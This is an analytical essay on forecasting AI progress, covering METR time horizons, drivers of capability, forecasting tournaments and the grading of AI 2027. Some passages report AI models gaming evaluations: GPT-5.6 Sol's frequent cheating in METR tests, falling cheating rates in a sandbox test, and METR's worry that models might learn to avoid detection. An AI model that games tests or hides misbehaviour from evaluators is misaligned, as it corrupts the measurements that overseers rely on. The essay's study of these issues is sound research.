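Farmer and Lafond tested extrapolation on the historical costs of products ranging from transistors to Japanese beer. They made forecasts from various past dates, using only the data available at the time, and compared each forecast with what happened. They made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead.

They modelled progress as a random walk with drift on a logarithmic scale. If *y*ₜ is the logarithm of the cost in year *t*, then

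*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ,

where *μ* is the drift, or average yearly change, and *n*ₜ is a random shock. On a logarithmic scale, a constant drift means a constant percentage change. The shocks accumulate, because an unusually good or bad year changes the starting point for every later year.

A forecaster has to estimate the drift from a limited number of past steps, *m*. The variance of the error, a measure of its spread, then grows roughly in proportion to

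*τ* + *τ*²/*m*

for a forecast *τ* steps ahead. The first term comes from new shocks. The second comes from misjudging the drift, which matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. With *m* = 6, the factor is 4.5 at three steps and about 27 at ten. The typical size of the error grows with the square root of this factor, so a forecast ten steps ahead misses by about 2.4 times as much as one three steps ahead.

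Errors in the real data grew at about this rate, but squared errors were roughly twice as large as this simple version implies. Shocks in successive years tended to go in the same direction, and the model fit well once Farmer and Lafond allowed for that. They found no clear bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast, which gives some support to damping over long periods.

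This is fairly strong evidence that trends in technology tend to continue, with two reservations. First, Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. They chose which to drop using each technology's whole record, which nobody forecasting at the time would have had, so their error estimates apply to technologies that turned out to keep improving. Second, technologies that improved faster also did so less predictably. DNA sequencing improved fastest, with costs falling by a factor of about 2.3 a year. Some measures of AI have grown faster than that, so they fall outside the range that Farmer and Lafond tested.

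Agreement between two extrapolations may also be weaker evidence than it seems. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on elapsed time with forecasts based on total units produced. When one method was wrong, the other was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known trend in AI capability is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR constructs it. Skilled professionals attempt self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task about six times. METR fits a curve to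 the results that relates the agent's probability of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*.

Here *α* reflects the agent's ability and *β* how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of *t* at which the right-hand side equals zero. For example, if *α* = 4.9, *β* = 0.7 and *t* is in minutes, the 50% horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes, while the 80% horizon is only about 32 minutes. The real gap has been about as large. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) found that it would take 14 months, or two doublings, for AI to go from a 50% success rate on a task to 80%.

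The time horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can work unattended. An agent with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

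*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and said growth might have sped up in 2024. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, so METR added longer ones. In January 2026, it published a revised doubling time of about 4.3 months for models since 2023. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), extended the tasks again. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months, and that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

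Growth remained exponential but was faster than the 2025 estimate. Kwa and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, which METR first measured in April 2025, a horizon of about 110 minutes. Doubling every seven months from there would have brought the horizon to about 12 hours by November 2026. Reaching a 40-hour week in those 19 months required a doubling roughly every 4.3 months. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between.

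These differences become large over longer periods. Over 24 months, the horizon grows by a factor of about 11 if it doubles every seven months, 64 if it doubles every four months, and about 100 if it doubles every 3.6 months.

Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a rough estimate of how uncertain such a forecast should be. If one step is four months, a forecaster who has two years of data and wants to look two years ahead has *m* and *τ* both equal to 6, which makes the factor 12. If random shocks typically move the horizon by half a doubling per step, the typical error is 0.5 × √12, or about 1.7 doublings. Around a central forecast of 64-fold growth, one typical error in each direction gives a range from about 19-fold to 212-fold. If squared errors are twice as large, as they were in Farmer and Lafond's tests, the range widens to between about 12-fold and 350-fold. The size of the shocks is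 a guess, but the low end of the wider range is close to what the seven-month trend would give.

### Will the causes of progress last?

Exponential growth ends when it meets a physical or economic limit, but early data may not show the limit approaching, because growth that will level off in an S-shape looks exponential at first. METR doesn't fit an S-shaped curve to its data because it sees no sign of slowing, and because tiny differences in the early data would put the ceiling at very different heights. A trend that hasn't slowed may still be near its ceiling, so a forecaster has to look at what is driving the growth. If the cost of training a leading model tripled every year from $1 billion, for example, it would reach $243 billion after five years, and developers might run out of money even if larger models still worked better.

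Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate two drivers, computing power and better algorithms. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, and modelled a system's capability *C* as

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*,

where *F* is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, *k* is how much capability rises with more computing power, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. Better algorithms alone would have contributed about 0.3, so progress might continue at roughly half speed if computing power stopped growing.

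Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of capability fell about sixfold a year. This estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from no fall to a 50-fold one, largely because they had to estimate *k* from only three families of Meta's Llama models.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms had been the main source of recent growth in capability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports his statement that most Claude models released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. If he is right about algorithms, a shortage of chips would slow progress less than forecasts based only on the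 size of training runs suggest. But new ideas are harder to schedule than new data centres, so a trend that depends on them may change speed more abruptly.

AI progress has already departed from its earlier trend at least once. Ho and colleagues found that it nearly doubled in speed around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research institute Epoch AI, reports a smaller acceleration of 40% in METR's time horizon, starting in October 2024. Epoch AI notes that both accelerations roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning. Neither date is certain. When Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time.

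A forecaster who had identified reinforcement learning as the cause could reasonably have expected the boost to be temporary. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, written after the January revision, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of computing spending. METR's measure had shown no such slowdown by November 2026.

Another measure changed even more sharply. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before reinforcement learning begins, so lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined figures OpenAI had published for 13 of its models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, so anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have underestimated the later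 rate of improvement by a factor of about seven.

AI itself may have become one of the drivers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra discusses METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. She thinks AI's contribution to research is the main reason the faster pace has continued, and writes that if the acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But she adds that researchers find the easiest improvements first, so AI has to help them more and more just to maintain the new pace.

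Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives AI less of the credit. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, but he puts the share below half, because Anthropic would also have had good reason to buy more computing power for experiments. He uses a model in which progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45.

With computing power fixed, doubling the rate of progress takes about 3.5 times as much research labour, whether human or AI. If computing power doubles too, doubling the labour is enough. On his account, continued acceleration depends more on buying chips, and a company can buy only as many as money and supply allow. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

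### When a measure stops tracking ability

A trend can continue after the measure no longer reflects what people care about. Pretraining loss, for example, leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

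Equal steps on a chart of AI time horizons need not be equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. A jump in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. METR also had no usable human timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the measured horizon grew exponentially.

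METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Agents do worse on messy tasks, and their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of letting a program score it. METR's November update included tasks that required judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports a similar result from Epoch AI. The two models had the highest scores on Epoch AI's capability index, but neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. A steep trend in horizons is therefore better evidence about tasks with checkable answers, including much of hacking, than about running a research programme or a company.

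Long tasks will also become impractical to time. If the horizon is now 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach a working year of about 2,000 hours in around 20 months. Each timed attempt by a person would then take a year, so METR would have to rely even more on estimates.

Specification gaming can also corrupt the measurement, because the model exploits the scoring. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated so often that the result depended mainly on how METR counted the cheating. METR (2026) published three estimates of the model's 50% time horizon.

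| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond METR's reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. At one doubling every four months, that is about 18 months of progress. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes a model look weaker than it is if it could have solved the task honestly, whereas counting cheating as success makes a model look stronger than it is if it could not have. If models cheat more with each generation, either rule could distort the slope of the trend as well as the latest point.

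An error in the latest point can also grow as forecasters extend the line. Farmer and Lafond's method estimates the drift from only the first and last points, so an error in the last one changes both the starting level and the slope of the forecast. With *m* and *τ* both equal to 6, the error doubles on the logarithmic scale. A 24-fold disagreement about GPT-5.6 Sol would grow to about 570-fold two years later. METR fits its line through many models, which reduces the effect of any single one, but this helps less if most new models cheat.

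METR still thought it unlikely that GPT-5.6 Sol was significantly more capable than other leading models, based partly on its results on other benchmarks and partly on the long-term trend. This was a reasonable use of a base rate. But a forecaster can't then count the model as new evidence for the trend, because METR had already used the trend to help interpret the model's result.

Measures may become even less reliable if developers have to meet limits based on them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) object that developers could game such a limit, for instance by building an extremely capable model that never uses the letter "Z". That model would predict ordinary text badly, so its high loss would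 make it look less capable than it was.

### From capability to propensity and harm

Capability trends have the most support of the three things people extrapolate in this debate. METR's series goes back to 2019, other measures have also risen, and past technologies give some idea of how large the forecasting errors should be. It is well supported to forecast that AI will handle substantially longer software tasks a year from now, but the speed of progress has changed too often to forecast exactly how much longer. Extrapolating from longer software tasks to superintelligence has even less support, because it requires the progress to carry over to work that is hard to score.

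No comparable series exists for propensity, or what systems tend to do when left to act. Gaming rates differ between tests and depend on how developers train a model, and METR notes that prompts and the exact wording of a task can change them too. In one recent comparison, Anthropic's sandbox test, the rate fell from 39% for Mythos 5 to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Another fall by the same ratio would put the next model at about 0.25%, but that estimate would be unreliable. With only one past change, Farmer and Lafond's error factor three steps ahead is 12 instead of 4.5, and there is no way to estimate the size of the random shocks.

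Developers nearly always try to raise capability, but the propensity to cheat has no such steady driver, and a new training method may raise or lower it. The direction of a trend can also be hard to interpret. METR says it could become more concerned about catastrophic misalignment if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, since they might have learned to avoid detection. The case for expecting more elaborate exploits is stronger because it rests on the skills models are gaining, not on a measured trend in how often they cheat.

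Harm is harder still to extrapolate, because it depends on what systems can reach and how well people defend themselves, as well as on capability and propensity. Dario Amodei's warning that a swarm of agents might soon be able to take over the internet involves all of these. Suppose there is an 80% chance that capability grows as fast as he expects. If it does, suppose there is a 50% chance that the agents are still inclined to attack, and if they are, a 20% chance that defences fail. The chance of all three is 8%, so someone who reported only the trend in capability would make the danger seem ten times as likely.

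A count of AI incidents could support a forecast of more incidents next year if companies report them consistently. It could not support a forecast of extinction in the same way, because none of the recorded incidents came close to causing it. Similarly, an insurer can use good records of kitchen fires to estimate how many to expect next year, but would have to study how closely the houses stand and whether the fire brigade has enough water to judge whether one fire could burn down the whole city.

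## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Past forecasts provide a check on premise 4, the claim that far more capable systems are coming soon. Researchers can score a forecast only if it has a date and an outcome that people can verify. For yes-or-no questions, a common measure is the Brier score,

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a confident wrong one scores 1. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 each time, so a forecaster with real insight should average less than that.

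### Early predictions that came too soon

In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do, but in 1985 they could do very little of it. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. If people in every decade say human-level AI is about twenty years away, their forecasts give no information about when it will arrive.

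Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Both deadlines have passed, and hospitals still employ and train radiologists. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His original remark treated reading scans as the whole job, but radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out procedures, so software could excel at that task without replacing them.

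These failures are a good reason to distrust a confident date from an eminent person. They are weaker evidence against today's forecasts, partly because Simon had no long series of measurements to extrapolate, and partly because people remember a spectacularly wrong forecast better than one that was roughly right.

### Forecasters who expected too little

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid forecasters to predict AI scores on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a collection of problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters' central estimate for June 2022 was 12.7%, but the actual score was 50.3%. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, predicting 57.1% when the result was 67.5%.

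Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later helped write the scenario AI 2027, said in July 2022 that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU". *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that he moved his median date for human-level AI, the date by which he thought it had a 50% chance of arriving, from about 2060 to about 2050.

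### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to compare long-term and short-term forecasts took place between June and October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, recruited 169 people for it. About half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. The others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other dangers.

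Participants went through four stages, working alone at first and later in teams that discussed the questions and wrote up their reasons. The organisers offered prizes for persuasive explanations. They could not reward accuracy about 2100 in the usual way, so for questions beyond 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say and earned more if they were right.

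Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median estimates. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. It also counted a fall in the population to below 5,000 as extinction.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
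| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The teams' arguments resembled those in the public dispute. People who gave low estimates doubted that AI would advance fast enough. They also said that killing everyone would be hard, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. People who gave high estimates listed many possible methods, including engineered diseases and attacks on supply chains, and argued that an AI might need to succeed only once.

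Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of debate, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Several participants, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback on a forecast, by which time he had forgotten his reasoning.

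Among those who answered a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 0.225%. It rose to 1% on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was therefore about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and still six times with it. Most of the disagreement was about what would happen after AGI arrived, which is the subject of premise 5, rather than when it would arrive.

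The groups also differed in ways unrelated to expertise. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading threat, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One commenter noted that 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. The experts who stayed may have been unusually willing to spend months thinking about the end of the world.

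### Did near-term accuracy tell the two groups apart?

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group had given to four AI results that then occurred. QuALITY tests understanding of long texts, and the International Mathematical Olympiad is a competition for the world's best school students.

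| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The experts gave each of the four results a probability 2.2 to 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did. Because the results came from similar models trained in similar ways, they are closer to one observation than to four, and a single such result favours the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of about 3. If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, which would strongly favour the experts' view.

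Across all the scored questions, however, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Some of those questions were about climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic, experts more so. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. The overall score also combines AI experts with specialists in other fields, so superforecasters and experts may still have differed in accuracy on AI alone.

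Even that difference would look small in Brier scores. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters would score 0.95 and the experts 0.84, though the experts had thought the result nearly four times as likely. The Brier score barely distinguishes between low probabilities when an unlikely event happens, and both groups' extinction estimates are very low.

The institute found no significant correlation between a person's accuracy on the scored questions and their estimate of any long-term risk. This is partly because the people most and least worried about AI had largely agreed on 45 shorter-term indicators, so neither side could gain much on the other. A question due in 2030 may be more revealing. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and the experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote a well-known book on superintelligence, will say by then that AGI exists. If he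 does, the result will favour the experts by a factor of nine, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.1 (0.99 ÷ 0.91).

Individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but even it didn't clearly beat the trend algorithm. Many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which favors such algorithms. Still, experienced forecasters gained little by departing from the trend, which is a reason to be cautious about doing so because of a clever argument.

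### A standing panel of experts

The institute now asks similar questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced these surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public. In the first results, experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about how fast it would advance.

The launch also showed how easily people can misread a forecast. According to the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to correct its account of a question that asked panellists to predict what the panel itself would later conclude, rather than how likely each outcome was. Someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, and it would be wrong to report this as a 20% chance of rapid progress.

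In June 2026 the panel revisited for the first time its year-old forecast of AI's effect on humanity by 2040. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel also forecast near-term progress on METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task AI can complete. The 2040 forecast can't be scored for many years, but the time-horizon forecasts can be scored sooner, and the scores will show whether experts have stopped underestimating AI or have begun to overestimate it.

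### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027 is a detailed scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over writing software at a leading company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The scenario gives dates for many of its figures, so people can check them as those dates pass.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the 2025 predictions in AI 2027, a scenario they had helped write. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated how fast each measure had moved compared with the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. It put the overall pace at about 0.65.

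| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |

The bug-fixing forecast was clearly too high. The scenario predicted that scores would rise 13 points from 72%, but the best model gained only 2.5. The accuracy of the time-horizon forecast depends on which version is used. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the underlying model, but only 0.66 times the pace shown in the shared graph, which contained an error. The first figure is the better test of the model, but readers saw the graph, so the second is the better test of the forecast they were given.

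In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised their overall estimate to between 0.7 and 0.9 in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but they had removed older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. Removing those scores, which were among the worst misses, probably raised the estimate, though coding agents had also improved quickly. They called the scenario's account of mid-2026 "more of a miss", because China had apparently not merged its AI projects into one national effort.

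Outside readers have questioned the grading. One commenter on the February grades thought a prediction that companies would update their models "frequently" was too vague to score, and asked how the gap between the leading company and its rivals could be judged without naming the leader. These objections to the qualitative grades are fair, but they matter less for the revenue and benchmark figures, which anyone can check.

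The authors have also repeatedly changed their forecast dates. The table shows their median forecasts for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks, although their definitions varied somewhat in the early years.

| When they gave the forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
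| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Newspapers reported the later dates given in January 2026 as a retreat from a prediction of doom in 2027. That was partly a misunderstanding, which the single year in the scenario's title made more likely. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timing resembled Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By the time they published it, both authors' medians were later than 2027.

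In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, then moved these medians about a year and a half earlier because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. In August, they moved the medians slightly earlier again.

It is reasonable to change a forecast when new evidence arrives. It would be more worrying if the predicted date always stayed the same distance away, which is the pattern Armstrong and Sotala found. Kokotajlo's median date doesn't fit that pattern, since it was about 52 years away in 2018 and about five years away in January 2026. But it moved nearly three years later in the year to January 2026 and then about a year and a half earlier within three months, which suggests that the exact year is not well established.

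The August forecasts will also be harder to score because they assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, without government action to slow it. If governments intervene and the forecasts don't come true by the predicted date, the forecasters could reasonably say that the forecasts were never tested.

Other forecasters also have mixed records. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judged three of its main predictions on track, two open, two too early to grade, and one clearly wrong, which was that freely available models would fade. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, has graded 33 of its own forecasts as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. This 48% success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how likely each event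 seemed at the time, since it would be impressive if most had seemed unlikely and poor if most had seemed almost certain.

### Do predicted limits hold up any better?

Predictions that AI will not manage something are also forecasts. AI later managed two of the tasks that Steven Pinker had cited as failures, counting trophies and working out that a person was alive in the afternoon. Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, an interview with the mathematician Daniel Litt, discussed whether AI could ever solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar reward. An OpenAI model has since solved one, the Navier-Stokes problem, in 88 hours.

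AI models have also improved quickly on difficult tests. When Phan and colleagues introduced Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many subjects, in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%. The newer model could use tools, so part of the rise reflects better conditions. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start.

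Some forecasters expected rapid progress, so it doesn't by itself prove that forecasters were wrong. It does count against anyone who treated a particular weakness as lasting. Benchmarks can also exaggerate the failures of sceptics, because researchers tend to build tests just beyond what current models can do, where progress is easiest to see, and have fewer tests of abilities that remain far out of reach.

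Some limits on AI have held so far. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who finds very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up profound new fields of mathematics. His claim describes current systems and sets no date, so it can't be scored as a forecast. To make a forecast that could be scored, a sceptic would have to predict, for example, that no AI will found a new field by the end of 2028, and say how people would recognise one.

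### Capabilities and economic effects

In a survey run by the AI Digest, forecasters predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached 81%. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, the same forecasters underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. These errors are the opposite of the pattern suggested by Hinton's mistake about radiologists, in which forecasters underestimate what AI can do and overestimate how fast people will adopt it.

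Revenue measures what people will pay for AI, which may differ from how much more they get done. METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers did some tasks with AI tools from early 2025 and others without them. The tasks took longer with the tools. A later METR study found that AI made programmers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this was too low because people who expected to benefit from AI were less willing to take part. When Anthropic surveyed its own staff in April 2026, their average estimate was a fourfold speed-up. Staff at an AI company may well use better tools than other programmers, but they may also overestimate how much the tools help.

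This uncertainty affects forecasts of capability as well. Lifland and colleagues now prefer to forecast the full automation of coding from the speed-up that AI gives programmers. If *u* is the present speed-up, *U* the speed-up at full automation and *d* the doubling time of *u* − 1, the wait is

*d* × log₂((*U* − 1) ÷ (*u* − 1)).

Kokotajlo's central estimates are a present speed-up of 2, a final one of 20 and a doubling time of five months. At that rate, the final speed-up would arrive in about 21 months, in the spring of 2028. It would take about 33 months starting from METR's figure of 1.2, and about 13 starting from the Anthropic staff's figure of 4. People who accept the same method can therefore differ by more than a year and a half because they disagree about how useful AI is today.

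Forecasts of AI's wider economic effects have been tested less, and they also depend on how slowly organisations adopt AI. Tournament participants who overestimated hydrogen and carbon capture underestimated a similar delay, since those technologies existed but few organisations had built them at scale. A forecast of mass unemployment based on a benchmark score also needs evidence about how employers behave.

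### Patel and Erdil

Two well-informed people can also see the same results and change their minds by different amounts. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described himself as "moderately bearish in the short term". Earlier in 2026 he would still have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030.

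Progress in mathematics did most to change Patel's mind. In 2024 models could barely solve problems from school competitions, and two years later they were settling questions that leading mathematicians had failed to answer for decades. He thinks AI research suits these systems even better, because mathematicians want to understand why a result is true, whereas AI companies mainly want a method that works and can usually test one by experiment. He believes much of the remaining progress will come from patiently trying combinations of known ideas, which AI already does well in mathematics. He also cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led more than 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

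In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a reader who uses AI at work every day says he sees nothing like the progress Patel describes. Patel replies that he has long argued that models are less productive because they learn poorly, and that it is naive to expect GPT-6 to automate all office work. His new forecast depends on AI research being an exception, so it doesn't require AI to be able to do most jobs now.

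In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of an intelligence explosion within three years at 10% to 20%. The main question is whether AI can improve itself many times over with a roughly fixed supply of chips and data. Erdil doubts there is enough evidence that it can, while Kokotajlo, who took the other side, thinks an explosion is more likely than not. Erdil's median forecast for the full automation of work is 2040.

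Erdil has also shortened his forecast. In an April 2025 interview with Patel, he thought AGI was about three decades away. The two milestones are not identical, but his change from the mid-2050s to 2040 is larger in years than Patel's, though he is still the more sceptical of the two.

Some of their disagreement will soon be testable. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence by then. Patel summarises Erdil's estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 as about 20% and Kokotajlo's as above 50%. If one happens, Kokotajlo will have given that outcome at least 2.5 times the probability Erdil did. If none happens, Erdil will have given that outcome at least 1.6 times the probability Kokotajlo did, which would be too small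 a difference to settle which of them understood AI better.

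## Can the probability of extinction from AI be estimated?

Nobody would be alive to check a correct forecast of human extinction, so estimates of the probability of extinction need some other support. A forecaster can count how often similar events have happened, reason through the steps that would have to occur, or make a personal judgement.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that none of these methods can estimate extinction risk from AI reliably enough to guide governments. They accept such forecasts as an academic exercise, or for a company to use in its own decisions. But a government has to justify restrictions to the people it restricts, and Narayanan and Kapoor think an expert's guess can't justify them.

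### Three ways to get a number

Past frequencies are a good basis for estimating the probability of a future event when it resembles the recorded ones. An insurer's estimate of accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers it used, and insurers can tolerate that much variation. Extinction from AI resembles nothing on record, and none of the reference classes that forecasters have tried shows whether anyone can build a superintelligence or keep control of one.

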